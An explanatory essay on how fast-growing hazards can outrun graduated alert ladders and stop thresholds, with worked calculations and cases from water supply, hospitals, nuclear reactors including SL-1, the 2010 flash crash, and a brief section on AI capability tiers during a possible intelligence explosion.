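# When hazards outrun graduated alert levels: tier skipping and the choice between ladders and single stop thresholds

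## Alert ladders, stop thresholds and what it means to skip a tier

Many safety systems respond to a growing danger in stages. The people in charge set several alert levels in advance, tie each one to a measurement, and write down what everyone should do when the measurement reaches that level. Flood authorities, stock exchanges, nuclear plants and, more recently, AI companies work this way. Staged alerts suit a danger that grows slowly, but a fast one can outpace them, as in the following invented case.

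A town draws its drinking water from a lake that sometimes has toxic algal blooms. At 10 micrograms of toxin per litre, the water board declares a yellow alert, warns the hospital and starts daily sampling. At 20 it declares orange and hires water tankers, which take two days to arrive. At 40 it declares red and closes the intake. One summer the toxin level starts to double daily. A sample taken on Monday morning contains 10 micrograms per litre, but the board doesn't receive the result until Wednesday morning, when it declares yellow and calls the hospital. The toxin reached the orange threshold on Tuesday and is now at 40, the red threshold, but the board has not ordered any tankers.

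### The parts of a ladder

The board's three colours form an *alert ladder*, a set of ranked alert levels called *tiers*. Each tier has its own *trigger*, the observable condition that puts it into force, and its own *response*, the actions people must then take.

American nuclear plants use a ladder with four classes, from Notification of Unusual Event up to General Emergency. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes the triggers for these classes as "pre-determined, site-specific, observable". Engineers set each trigger beforehand, so that nobody has to argue about it during an accident. They fit it to the plant and base it on something an operator can see or read.

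The Nuclear Energy Institute, the nuclear industry's trade association, publishes the guide that plants use to write their own ladders. The draft seventh revision of *Development of Emergency Action Levels for Non-Passive Reactors* distinguishes the "initiating condition", which is the event that calls for a declaration, from the "emergency action level", which is the threshold that defines when that event has occurred. (The NRC lists the final text, of September 2024, among the guidance it accepts.) For the water board, the condition is poisonous drinking water, and the threshold is a figure on a laboratory sheet. Usually the water is poisonous when the figure reaches the threshold, but either can happen without the other.

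Whether a ladder keeps up with a hazard depends on two lengths of time. *Dwell time* is how long a growing hazard takes to go from one tier's trigger to the next. *Response time* is how long it takes to complete the response after a trigger is crossed, including measuring, judging, deciding and acting. At the lake, the dwell time was one day, but measuring alone took two days.

A *single stop threshold* is simpler than a ladder because it has one trigger and one response, a halt, with no lower tiers. The board could drop its colours and close the intake whenever the toxin reached a chosen figure. It would have fewer decisions to make, but it would still have to wait for the laboratory. Even with a stop set at 10, it would have closed the intake on Wednesday, with the lake at 40. The *overshoot* is how far a hazard grows past a trigger before the response takes effect.

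Nuclear reactors have stop thresholds as well as alert ladders. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute, 11 reactors at four sites shut down automatically when an earthquake struck off the Japanese island of Honshu in March 2011. The earthquake and the tsunami that followed knocked out most of the electrical power at Fukushima Dai-ichi, and three reactors suffered core damage even though they had shut down. A halt stops the activity that adds to the danger, but the remaining work, such as cooling a core or supplying a town with water, still requires people and equipment that someone has arranged in advance.

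### Information and preparation

The NRC's *Emergency Classification* groups events by their potential or actual consequences and by the resulting onsite and offsite response actions. These correspond to the two functions of an alert ladder. The current tier shows people how serious the situation is, and at the lower tiers they also prepare for the actions required at higher ones.

The more visible job of an alert ladder is to inform. Each tier sums up many instrument readings in one word that a control room, a county sheriff and a newspaper can all use in the same sense. The Nuclear Energy Institute wants plants that follow its guide to classify similar events the same way, so that the word means the same thing at each plant. The tier also sets the size of the response. The State of Arizona, on its page *Emergency Action Level*, calls this a "graded response", scaled to how seriously the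 condition threatens the plant and the public. Underestimating a threat is dangerous, but so is overestimating it, since people can be harmed during an evacuation, as the Institute points out. A ladder lets officials respond to weak evidence with minor measures and keep the more disruptive ones for strong evidence.

Preparation is easier to overlook because it matters only if things get worse. The NRC states a purpose for each class, and for the middle classes that purpose is largely to prepare for the next one up. At the second class, emergency personnel must be available in case the situation becomes more serious. At the third, staff fill the emergency centres, monitoring teams go out, and the people who would evacuate nearby areas report to their duty stations. Predetermined measures to protect the public start only at the fourth.

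Designers look for early signs that can define the lower tiers. Under the Nuclear Energy Institute's scheme, a loss of all alternating-current power for more than 15 minutes puts an operating plant in the third class, and the Institute placed the events that lead up to such a loss in the two classes below. The lower tiers help only if an accident passes through the early signs slowly enough for people to act on them.

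An alert can be accurate without leaving enough time to respond. Suppose a visiting chemist with a portable kit had tested the lake on Wednesday morning and immediately got a reading of 40. The board would have been right to declare red, but the tankers would still have been two days away.

### Direct entry, overrun and the missed trigger

People speak of a danger "skipping" a tier when any of three things has happened. Each has a different cause and costs something different.

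*Direct entry* means declaring a high tier without first declaring the lower ones, as the rules allow. The Nuclear Energy Institute instructs operators to find the highest threshold the plant has met and declare the corresponding class. If conditions for both the second and third classes are present, the operator declares the third. Requiring the operator to declare the lower classes first would be foolish, because the public would be misinformed until the operator reached the right one. In the lake, direct entry would happen if a storm flushed a mature bloom down from another reservoir overnight and the first sample read 45.

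Direct entry to a higher tier preserves the information in the alert but disrupts preparation. Staff who would have been at their stations under a lower tier are still at home, and everything the lower tiers would have set in motion has to happen late and all at once. Reading the gauges faster would not help, because there was no earlier stage to detect. Standing readiness, such as a permanent contract for tankers, does help, but it costs money even in years without a bloom.

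In an *overrun*, the hazard does pass through the lower tier, but it reaches a higher one before the response to the lower one is complete. Its dwell time in the lower tier is shorter than the response time, as happened with the water board.

Nuclear regulation limits part of the delay. Plants must be able to assess, classify and declare an emergency within 15 minutes of operators having indications that a threshold has been crossed, and the Nuclear Energy Institute warns against treating this as a grace period for putting off a declaration. But when a threshold depends on an analysis, such as a chemical sample or a dose calculation, the 15 minutes begin only once the result is available. The water board would easily have met such a limit, since it declared yellow within minutes of a result that was two days old. The limit also leaves out the time that staff need to travel and teams need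 to set out after a declaration. The NRC has been aware of the problem since at least 2007, when its *Regulatory Issue Summaries* included a clarification of its guidance on emergency notifications "During Quickly Changing Events".

When a hazard outruns the declared tier, preparation is only half done and the tier is out of date. An outdated tier can be worse than none, because a hospital that has just heard "yellow" will plan for yellow. Overrun also strains the operators who first classify the emergency. The Institute points out that they may have other critical tasks at that moment and will probably have little help. If the danger climbs again, they have to drop one response and begin the next.

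A *missed trigger* occurs when the danger grows but the ladder does not respond. Sometimes the ladder measures the wrong thing, as when a laboratory tests for one toxin and the algae produce another. Sometimes a rule or a fault has switched the ladder off, or nobody wrote a threshold for the form the danger takes. During the flash crash of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, the market-wide trading halts never took effect.

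Much of the Nuclear Energy Institute's guide is precautions against this. Threshold values should lie within the instrument's calibrated range. A threshold should never be defined as "off-scale high", because an operator may be unable to tell that reading from a broken meter. One set of triggers is based on radiation levels and another on the state of the physical barriers around the fuel, so a release that doesn't trip one set may trip the other. The shift manager may also declare an emergency on judgement alone when events fit the definition of a class. The guide still allows for emergencies that staff discover only after they have ended, which the plant does not declare but reports to the NRC within an hour of discovery.

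When no alert is issued, nobody prepares because nobody knows there is anything to prepare for. People may even be reassured by the lack of an alert. A single stop threshold is fully exposed to this failure because it has only one trigger, but a ladder whose tiers all depend on the same gauge is no safer.

A log in which the top tier appears first fits any of the three cases. They can be told apart by whether the hazard spent any time above a lower trigger but below a higher one. If it did not, the case is true direct entry. If it did, and the responders were still measuring or deciding when that period ended, they were overrun, though their declaration may look like direct entry on paper. If the gauges showed nothing during that period, the trigger missed the hazard. Real events can mix these cases, and the official record often preserves only the time of the declaration.

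### A fast climb in AI

An *intelligence explosion* is a rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI systems improving AI. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) put the pace at years of advances in months or less. They describe a feedback loop in which AI systems take over more of AI research and act as a larger and faster workforce, which builds better systems that enlarge the workforce again. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" for the mechanism, "intelligence explosion" for the process, and "singularity" for the supposed end state. Economists sometimes use "intelligence explosion" more strictly. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reserve it for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. The looser sense is the useful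 one for alert tiers, because a hazard can outrun a response long before it goes to infinity.

It is uncertain whether this will happen. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues disagree that it is unquestionable, because in their models the loop can fade if new ideas become harder to find, or stall for lack of an input such as computing power or human labour. They roughly calculate that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself, though it appears to be strengthening. Chan and colleagues also place current systems below the threshold. The acceleration could not last for ever, but the ceiling on the efficiency of AI software seems very far above present levels, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), so it would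 be unwise to expect progress to level off between two tiers.

Whether the climb is smooth or stepped matters as well as its speed. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) stresses that many of these feedback loops move in discrete steps, some of which could take months or years. One such step might carry a new system past two triggers between one round of tests and the next. That would be closer to direct entry than to overrun, and getting the committee to decide faster would not fix it.

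The leading AI developers now rank dangerous capabilities in tiers and prescribe stronger safeguards for higher tiers. Their ladders, like the nuclear ones, rest on the hope that there will be time at each tier to prepare for the next.

Chan and colleagues argue that progress during an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, so governments need to have preparations in place beforehand, ready to use as evidence comes in. Some legal, institutional and physical safeguards take years to build. If the top tier were only months away, a middle tier would be of little use as a signal to start building them. It could be very useful as a signal to switch on safeguards that already existed, provided this could be done before the next trigger.

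## When a hazard grows faster than the response to it

Chemical engineers routinely calculate whether an operator will have time to act between an alarm and an accident. *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) divides the gap between the alarm setting and the level at which the equipment may fail by the speed at which the reading is changing. If an alarm sounds 40 degrees below a vessel's limit and the temperature is rising by 2 degrees a minute, the operator has 20 minutes to detect the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act. The industry guideline it follows sets the minimum time for a safety alarm at about 20 to 30 minutes.

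Akintoye and Harrow applied the method to the design of a plant that makes para-xylene, an ingredient of polyester. In one simulated fault, a valve above a distillation column shuts, and the pressure climbs from its normal 0.6 bar past an alarm at 0.9 bar towards the column's limit of 5.3 bar. Although the limit is almost six times the alarm setting, the time available to respond fell well below the guideline minimum in this and two other simulated faults, and they concluded that the alarms could not count as a layer of protection.

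When a reading rises steadily, the time it takes to cross a gap is the gap divided by the speed. Algal blooms, epidemics and chain reactions multiply, so the calculation has to count doublings instead.

### How long a hazard stays in one tier

Suppose a hazard doubles every *d* days and each trigger is *k* times as high as the one below it. To climb from one trigger to the next, the hazard must double log₂(*k*) times, where log₂(*k*) is the power of 2 that equals *k*. Each doubling takes *d* days, so:

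dwell time = *d* × log₂(*k*)

The lake's triggers were one doubling apart. Triggers that differ by a factor of ten, like the radiation-dose triggers for the upper emergency classes at American nuclear plants, are 3.32 doublings apart.

A tier is fully effective only if the response time, *L*, is shorter than the dwell time. For example, a hypothetical hospital group screens patients weekly for a drug-resistant infection, with triggers at 1, 10 and 100 carriers per 10,000 patients. Up to 7 days can pass before anyone takes a sample. The laboratory then needs 5 days to assess the samples, a committee meets within 3 days to decide, and staff take 10 days to open an isolation ward. In the worst case, *L* is 25 days.

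If the infection carries on growing at the same pace until the ward opens, the outcome depends on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Time from the first trigger to the second | Carriers per 10,000 when the first response is complete |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 33 days | 6 |
| 7.5 days | 25 days | 10 |
| 5 days | 17 days | 32 |
| 3 days | 10 days | about 320 |

The hospital's staff and rules are the same in every row. The ladder works when the infection doubles every 10 days. At a doubling time of 7.5 days, the ward opens just as the infection reaches the second trigger, and at 5 days it opens more than a week after that trigger. At 3 days, the infection crosses all three triggers before the hospital completes its response to the lowest one.

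Spacing the triggers further apart lengthens dwell time only slowly, because dwell time is proportional to the logarithm of *k*. To double dwell time, the hospital would have to square the ratio, from 10 to 100, and a hazard that grows twice as fast would cancel that gain. Wider spacing also means putting either the lower trigger where readings are faint or the upper one closer to disaster.

Shortening the response is usually the better choice, and a day saved at any stage helps equally to finish in time. Daily screening would cut *L* to 19 days, and a ward that staff could open in one day would cut it to 16. Only daily screening would also keep the declared tier closer to the true one, because a ready ward doesn't give the committee more recent infection data.

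A lower tier can also slow the hazard, which leaves more time for the later tiers. If the first response included better hand hygiene and lengthened the doubling time from 5 days to 10, the later tiers would have twice as long. The table leaves out this benefit, which is a reason to act early even when the response is incomplete.

### A single stop threshold faces the same race

If the hospital replaced its tiers with a single threshold, *X*, for closing its doors to new patients, it could calculate the overshoot in advance. With a halt that takes *L* days:

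level when the halt takes effect = *X* × 2^(*L*/*d*)

If a hazard doubles every *d* days and the response takes *L* days, planners can keep it from exceeding a harmful level only by setting the threshold at or below that level divided by 2^(*L*/*d*). Suppose the harmful level is 100 carriers per 10,000, the infection doubles every 5 days, and closing the hospital takes 10 days from the crossing. The infection doubles twice in that time, so the threshold can be no higher than 25, a quarter of the harmful level. If the infection doubled every 2.5 days instead, the same threshold would let the number of carriers reach 400 per 10,000 by the time the hospital closed.

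A stop threshold therefore protects against growth up to a certain speed, which someone has to choose in advance. American reactor rules make this choice explicit. The NRC's *Limiting safety system settings* requires automatic protection to be set so that it corrects the situation before the reactor exceeds its safety limit.

The industry's setpoint standard, from the automation society ISA (2018), cites a federal regulation that requires the setting to handle "the most severe abnormal situation anticipated". ISA also warns that instrument settings drift, so designers need an extra margin for error.

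A threshold set for the fastest plausible growth triggers a halt earlier than necessary when growth turns out to be slow. At a doubling time of 10 days, the hospital's threshold of 25 would close its doors when infections were on course to reach only 50. Planners can stop later without taking more risk only if they make the halt quicker.

Engineers who design automatic trips, which shut down equipment without an operator, divide the time needed to stop into parts, much as the hospital does. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, adds up the delays of the sensor, the logic that processes its signal and the valve or switch that acts. The total must be shorter than the time from the trip point to the harm, less an allowance for an inaccurate setting. By a common rule of thumb, it should be less than half that time. Dearden finds the rule somewhat arbitrary but sees good reason for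 some margin, because responses slow with age as deposits build up, valves stick and sensors become sluggish. A margin of half covers a response time that grows by about 7% a year, compounded, over ten years.

In practice, a stop threshold often works better than a ladder when a hazard grows quickly, because a halt can take less time than the ladder's preparations. A ladder would work just as well if its top tier had the same trigger and an equally quick halt. The lower tiers affect the overshoot only if they slow the hazard's growth or prepare people to stop faster.

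### When each doubling is quicker than the last

So far the doubling time has stayed fixed. In a feedback loop, such as AI systems improving AI, each doubling may take less time than the one before. Let the first doubling take *t*₀ days and each later one a fraction *f* of its predecessor. The total is *t*₀ + *f t*₀ + *f*²*t*₀ and so on, a series that adds up to a finite number whenever *f* is less than 1:

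time for all the doublings together = *t*₀ / (1 − *f*)

If the first doubling takes 120 days and *f* is 0.7, so that each doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, the first four take 120, 84, 59 and 41 days, and the infinite series adds up to 400 days. No physical quantity can double forever, so the acceleration must end before day 400. While it lasts, the formula shows how little time remains.

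Suppose a ladder has a trigger at every doubling and each response takes 60 days. The first response finishes 60 days before the next trigger, and the second finishes 24 days before. By day 204, officials have finished every response on time. But the third response finishes about a day after the next trigger, the fourth 19 days after and the fifth 31 days after. The early successes were poor evidence about the later tiers because the margin shrank each time.

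Accelerating growth is a problem for a single stop threshold too. By day 333 the hazard has doubled five times, most recently in 29 days. An official who expects that pace to continue would allow for two more doublings during a 60-day halt and leave a fourfold margin. But the hazard doubles six more times in those 60 days, growing 64-fold. To set the threshold safely, the official needs to estimate the acceleration as well as the current speed.

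That estimate is hard to make early. If *f* were 0.8, the second doubling would take 96 days instead of 84, a difference that is easy to miss with a few noisy measurements. Yet the total would be 600 days instead of 400, and at 0.9 it would be 1,200.

### Sudden jumps and skips that are only apparent

Some hazards grow too fast to leave an interval to measure. The NRC's *Issue 90*, a review of early-acting reactor trips, gives an example of one set of triggers used for faults that develop at very different speeds. During start-up, a pressurised-water reactor typically has one trip at roughly 0.01% of full power and others at 25%.

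If a malfunction slowly dilutes the boron that restrains the chain reaction, the operator may have an hour or more to act. A shutdown gives the operator more time, but someone still has to stop the dilution. In a faster fault, power can grow by a factor of 2.72 about every 10 seconds. If that rate held, power would take about 80 seconds to rise from the lower trip setting to the higher one, so a working lower trip makes a real difference. If the reactor ejects a control rod, any significant power surge is too fast for the lower trip's earlier action to help much. The lower trip is then useful mainly as a backup in case the higher one fails.

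The same review shows that a lower trigger can be neglected when no official calculation depends on it. Safety analyses did not rely on these early trips, and the operating rules of older plants did not mention them. NRC inspectors found that plants often did little or no maintenance on them. In its estimates, the NRC assumed that a neglected trip would fail once in 100 demands, compared with once in 10,000 for the other trips.

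A hazard can appear to skip a tier if it passes through that tier between measurements. Suppose the hospital's infection doubles every 1.5 days, and so takes five days to grow from the trigger at 10 to the one at 100, but the hospital screens only once a week. One week's result might be 6 and the next about 150, which would look like direct entry to the top tier. If screening days fall at random, about two in every seven such outbreaks would leave no reading in the middle tier.

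The interval between readings must be shorter than the dwell time to guarantee at least one reading in each tier. It must be shorter still to allow a timely response, because the laboratory, the committee and the ward also need days to act. If readings were too far apart, only a stored sample or an independent instrument can show whether the hazard passed through the intermediate tiers or skipped them.

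A faint signal takes time to measure, so more frequent readings are not always possible. Ferrucci, Ríos and colleagues (2014), in *Use of Pulse-Mode Neutron Flux-Change-Rate as a Trip Condition*, tested a meter that counts pulses from a neutron detector in a research reactor. At one pulse per second, each reading took about 31 seconds and had a typical error of 9%. At 10,000 pulses per second, a reading took about a hundredth of a second and the error was 2%. The meter was therefore slowest at low pulse rates, where an early warning would leave the most time to act.

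The counting method also affects how quickly a meter responds. In a simulation, the count jumped from 100 to 10,000 pulses per second. A conventional meter that counted over fixed one-second windows took 1.5 seconds to register the change. The adaptive meter built by Ferrucci and colleagues, which shortens its counting time when the pulse rate changes abruptly, took less than 0.1 seconds.

### Triggers on the rate of growth

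An obvious remedy for fast growth is a rate trigger, which starts the response when the hazard is growing quickly, even if it is still small. A level trigger has to wait until the hazard is large.

Reactor engineers express the rate of power growth as a *period*, the time power takes to grow by a factor of about 2.72. The doubling time is about 0.69 of the period, so a reactor on a 10-second period doubles its power roughly every 7 seconds. A *period trip* shuts the reactor down when the period becomes too short. If the period trip works, the ordinary level trip needs only enough margin to cover growth too slow to set off the period trip.

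The weakness is noise. Neutrons reach a detector at random moments, and at low power a chance cluster of pulses can look like very rapid growth. *The Log Count Rate Period Meter Used with Safety Circuits* gives equations for how often such noise will cause a false shutdown. Engineers can filter the signal to make false shutdowns rarer, but the filter also delays the response to a true emergency, which makes *L* longer in the formulas.

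Argonne National Laboratory's patent *Period meter for reactors* describes a meter that tracks the growth rate continuously at high power. At low power, the meter compares readings taken a fixed time apart, which makes noise less likely to shut the reactor down.

According to Ferrucci and colleagues, traditional instruments fluctuated so much at low counts that designers had to remove the rate reading from the automatic shutdown system and use it only to block further withdrawal of the control rods. That is a sensible use of a doubtful signal, since a false alarm then pauses start-up instead of causing a full shutdown.

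Ferrucci and colleagues wanted to put the rate reading back into the shutdown system. They assumed that normal start-up would stay at or below growth of 3% per second, set the trip at 7%, and simulated 100 runs at each of several growth rates. The trip fired every time at 7% and 8%, in almost half the runs at 6%, and never at 4% or below. The trip point was therefore imprecise, but the range in which it fired inconsistently was well above normal operation.

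The delay depended heavily on the starting count rate. With growth of 8% per second from 10,000 pulses per second, the trip took about 10 seconds, and the rate slightly more than doubled in that time. From one pulse per second, the trip took more than a minute, and the rate grew about 240-fold. An overshoot that large may be harmless from such a low starting point, but it shows that a rate trigger needs time to confirm that growth is real.

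The second method detects rapid growth without calculating the rate directly. A circuit keeps a copy of the reading that can rise by no more than 4% per second. If the real reading grows faster than that, the reactor shuts down once the reading is about four times as high as the copy. The circuit ignores counts below 20 per second, where measurement delays could look like sudden growth. Using two different methods makes it less likely that one flaw will disable both.

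A rate trigger cannot replace a level trigger. A hazard can reach a harmful level slowly, and a jump may be over before any instrument has measured its speed.

### Growth too fast for any trip

The SL-1 was a small American military reactor in Idaho, a design meant to supply heat and electricity to remote sites such as Arctic radar stations. On the evening of 3 January 1961, three men were on top of the reactor, working with the central control rod. Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle* says that lifting a rod three inches was safe. Investigators later found the central rod stuck at a position corresponding to a 20-inch withdrawal. General Electric's *Final Report of SL-1 Recovery Operation* concluded that only withdrawal by hand fitted the evidence.

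General Electric's *Additional Analysis of the SL-1 Excursion* (1962) calculated that the reactor's initial period was about 3.6 milliseconds, which means its power doubled every 2.5 milliseconds. At that rate, power would rise from the reactor's design level of 3 megawatts to 20 gigawatts in about 32 milliseconds. OSTI's *SL-1 Accident Briefing Report* gives a peak of nearly 20 gigawatts and a climb of four milliseconds, but at General Electric's growth rate, four milliseconds would cover only the final tripling of power. Even the adaptive meter from Argentina, which responds in just under 0.1 seconds, could have been too late, and after the meter responds, a trip must still move something to stop the reaction.

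Only the physics of the core could act quickly enough. In this type of reactor, water slows the neutrons, which keeps the chain reaction going. Heat drives water out of the core in three increasingly violent ways. The fuel plates and the water expand, then the water boils, and finally the plates burst and throw the water aside.

These built-in limits have response times too. General Electric calculated that expansion alone could have checked a surge in SL-1 with a period of about 125 milliseconds or longer. Checking a faster one required steam, which did not form as soon as the plates reached boiling point. Enough of it would have taken at least 6 milliseconds to form, and at SL-1's period, power could more than quadruple in that time. The centres of the hottest plates vaporised before enough steam had formed, and their bursting probably did most to end the surge, which destroyed a fifth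 of the core. Idaho National Laboratory's shorter account attributes the end of the surge to steam, but in both accounts the reaction stopped because the core lost its water.

The design of SL-1's plates made the delay worse. They were twice as thick as those in comparable test reactors and had about half the surface area for a given volume of core. Their thick metal covering slowed the flow of heat to the water, so the interior of the fuel had longer to heat up.

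The chain reaction stopped, but steam drove the water above the core against the lid at 160 feet per second, the entire vessel jumped nine feet, and all three men died. A physical limit can guarantee that a hazard will stop growing, but the hazard may still reach an intolerable level first.

Later designers reduced the growth a mistake could cause. *The SL-1 disaster*, from What is Nuclear, describes control rod drives that prevent rapid withdrawal, and a rule that moving one rod should never be enough to start a chain reaction in a shut-down core. The drives lengthen the doubling time and the rule limits the size of a jump, so both work before any alarm is needed.

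## The 2010 flash crash and the market halts that did not fire

American stock exchanges adopted a ladder of trading halts in 1988, a year after a severe crash. If share prices fall far enough in a day, the exchanges pause all trading, generally for longer after bigger falls. A notice in the Federal Register (2011) calls the system a "speed bump" that gives buyers and sellers time to notice and respond to a large move, after which prices can settle at a new level.

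In the *flash crash* of 6 May 2010, the main share indices lost more than 5% in about five minutes and gained more than 5% in the next ten. No market-wide halt took effect because the fall was too small to trigger the ladder, and it would have been too small even if it had taken all day. This contradicts a common reading that computerised trading had outrun the ladder.

### The ladder in force that afternoon

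The halts were set to trigger if the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies' shares, fell 10%, 20% or 30% in one day. The length of a halt depended on the time of day. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading, later reviewed these rules. The table follows the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022).

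| Fall in the Dow | Before 1 pm | 1 pm to 2 pm | 2 pm to 2:30 pm | From 2:30 pm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 hour | 1 hour | 30 minutes | no halt |
| 20% | 2 hours | 1 hour | rest of the day | rest of the day |
| 30% | rest of the day | rest of the day | rest of the day | rest of the day |

From 2:30 pm, for the last hour and a half of trading, the ladder was in effect a single stop threshold at 20%. The lowest tier no longer triggered any response, and the 30% tier added nothing because a 20% fall would already close the market until the next day.

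The steepest part of the flash crash began at about 2:40 pm, ten minutes after the lowest tier had stopped applying. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) kept the 2:30 pm cutoff for some time afterwards. NYSE's *New Rule 80B Circuit Breaker Levels for First Quarter 2011* (2010) still states that after a 10% fall at or after 2:30 pm, "trading shall continue, unless there is a Level 2 Halt".

### From 2:32 pm to 3 pm

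The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, reconstructed the afternoon in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). According to the report, traders were already nervous about Greek government debt. By 2:30 pm the Dow was down about 2.5%. Buyers were also withdrawing from the E-Mini, a heavily traded futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies. Its waiting buy orders had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

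At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The program sold the contracts in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of this size, the company had combined manual trading with programs that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

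High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts the fund sold. Between 2:41 and 2:44 pm they sold about 2,000 of them to reduce their holdings, while trading nearly 140,000 contracts, largely back and forth. The fund's program tracked volume, so it sold faster as trading increased, even though heavy trading did not mean more buyers wanted to keep the contracts. In those four minutes the E-Mini's price fell by about 3%.

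In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The buy orders waiting in the market had fallen to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7%.

By 2:45 pm, longer-term investors had sold more than 80,000 contracts, including about 35,000 sold by the mutual fund's program. Other longer-term investors had bought only about 50,000.

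The fall spread to shares because some traders bought the cheap futures and sold the corresponding shares, which had not yet fallen as far. SEC and CFTC (2010) slides show how closely the indices moved together:

| Time | Dow | S&P 500 | E-Mini futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:00 pm | −1.51% | −1.78% | −1.78% |
| 2:40 pm | −3.91% | −4.35% | −4.43% |
| Low, 2:45 to 2:47 pm | −9.16% | −8.58% | −9.18% |
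| 3:00 pm | −5.00% | −4.90% | −5.12% |
| 4:00 pm | −3.26% | −3.30% | −3.48% |

All the figures compare prices with the previous day's close. At its lowest, the Dow was less than one percentage point short of the 10% trigger. Reaching that trigger would not have halted trading at that hour.

A separate crisis in individual shares began as the index futures were about to recover. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programmed their systems to pause after a sharp price move so that staff could look into it. Those staff had to work out whether the prices were real, how much the firm had lost and whether the exchanges would later cancel its trades. Some feared there had been a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Many firms offered worse prices or smaller amounts, and a significant number stopped trading altogether.

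With them gone, the only bids left for some sell orders were *stub quotes*, prices so far from the market that the firms posting them never expected a trade. Shares in a few well-known companies sold for a penny, and some trades went through at $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3 pm, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds were made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 pm. The exchanges cancelled those trades that evening. By about 3 pm, people had checked their systems and returned, and most prices were back to normal.

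### The five-second pause

One automatic stop did fire at 2:45:28 pm, when the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's *stop logic* feature paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Its trigger did not depend on how far the market had fallen that day.

It checks for a chain reaction. Many traders leave *stop-loss orders*, instructions to sell if the price drops to a chosen level, and one such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) explains that the exchange's computer pauses trading when the latest price would set off a series of these orders and move the E-Mini more than six points. At the day's low of 1,056, six points was a little under 0.6%. The trigger could therefore pause trading over the risk of a small further fall, whereas at that hour the market-wide ladder would not halt trading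 until the Dow was down 20% on the day.

Trading resumed at 2:45:33 pm. Duffy (2010), testifying for the exchange's owner, CME Group, told the US Senate that the contract reopened at 1,056.75 and rose more than 40 points in three minutes. The mutual fund's program kept selling until about 2:51 pm, but by then prices were rising rapidly.

CME Group (2010) presents the pause as a success and has urged regulators to require similar ones in other markets. The timing is good evidence for this view, and the regulators' staffs found that selling pressure eased and buying interest increased during the five seconds. Still, this was one episode, and the price had already fallen more than 5% in under five minutes, which might have attracted buyers without a pause. The exchange also has an interest in crediting its own safeguard.

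Five seconds is too short for most people to learn what has happened and decide to buy. It may be long enough for automated traders to place new orders, and they did much of the trading in the E-Mini. Recovery took about 15 minutes in the share market, where firms had to wait for staff to check the situation.

A pause on one exchange did not necessarily stop the selling elsewhere. NYSE had its own mechanism for slowing trading in a share after a large price move, but other exchanges could keep trading it. CME Group reports that NYSE slowed trading in Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, at 2:45:52 pm. The shares reached their low 83 seconds later, 36% below their 2:40 pm price.

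CME Group argues that orders moved from NYSE to places with fewer buyers, but the times it gives do not support this for every share. It says NYSE slowed trading in 3M, another Dow company, at 2:50:36 pm, but the preliminary report puts 3M's low more than four minutes earlier. The regulators' staffs had heard both that NYSE's mechanism worsened the falls and that it softened them, and in May 2010 they left the question open.

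### Speed and the choice of measure

The flash crash never reached the ladder's first trigger, so in the terms used for other hazards it was a missed trigger, not a skipped tier. The miss had three separate causes: the threshold was too high for this fall, a clause had switched off the response, and an index could not show how badly some shares were doing.

Speed explains none of the three, so a faster ladder with the same rules would have made no difference. The Dow's 9.16% fall would not have reached the 10% trigger even if it had taken six hours. If the index had drifted past 10% at 3 pm, the time-of-day clause would still have prevented a halt.

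The speed of the fall explains much of the harm. If prices had fallen over six hours instead of five minutes, cautious firms could have checked their data and returned to the market, and investors could have withdrawn their stop-loss orders. Instead, people who had left instructions to sell at any price sold for almost nothing.

The choice of measure mattered most for the shares that collapsed. About 86% of shares and funds stayed within 10% of their 2:40 pm price at their lowest, and only four of the Dow's 30 companies fell further than that. An average over companies could not show how far the other shares were falling. For a while, the indices were recovering even as some shares were still falling towards a penny.

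Even so, a lower trigger on an index might have helped. The exchanges now halt trading when the S&P 500 falls 7%. On 6 May it was down 4.35% at 2:40 pm and 8.58% at its lowest. Judging by the path of the futures, it probably passed 7% at around 2:44 pm, shortly before the low. A 15-minute halt from then would have lasted until about 3 pm, covering most of the time when individual shares traded at absurd prices.

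That would have been partly luck, because the collapse of individual shares followed a large fall in the index closely enough for one halt to cover both. A similar failure in a few dozen companies on a calm day would not set off any index trigger.

### Repairs after the crash

The SEC and the exchanges then added a trigger for each share. If a share's price moved 10% within five minutes, trading in it paused for five minutes on every American market. The trigger was based on how fast the price changed, and because it covered all the exchanges, orders could not move from one to another as they may have done on 6 May. The SEC approved these pauses for companies in the S&P 500 on 10 June 2010, five weeks after the crash, and extended them to the wider Russell 1000 index and some funds on 10 September.

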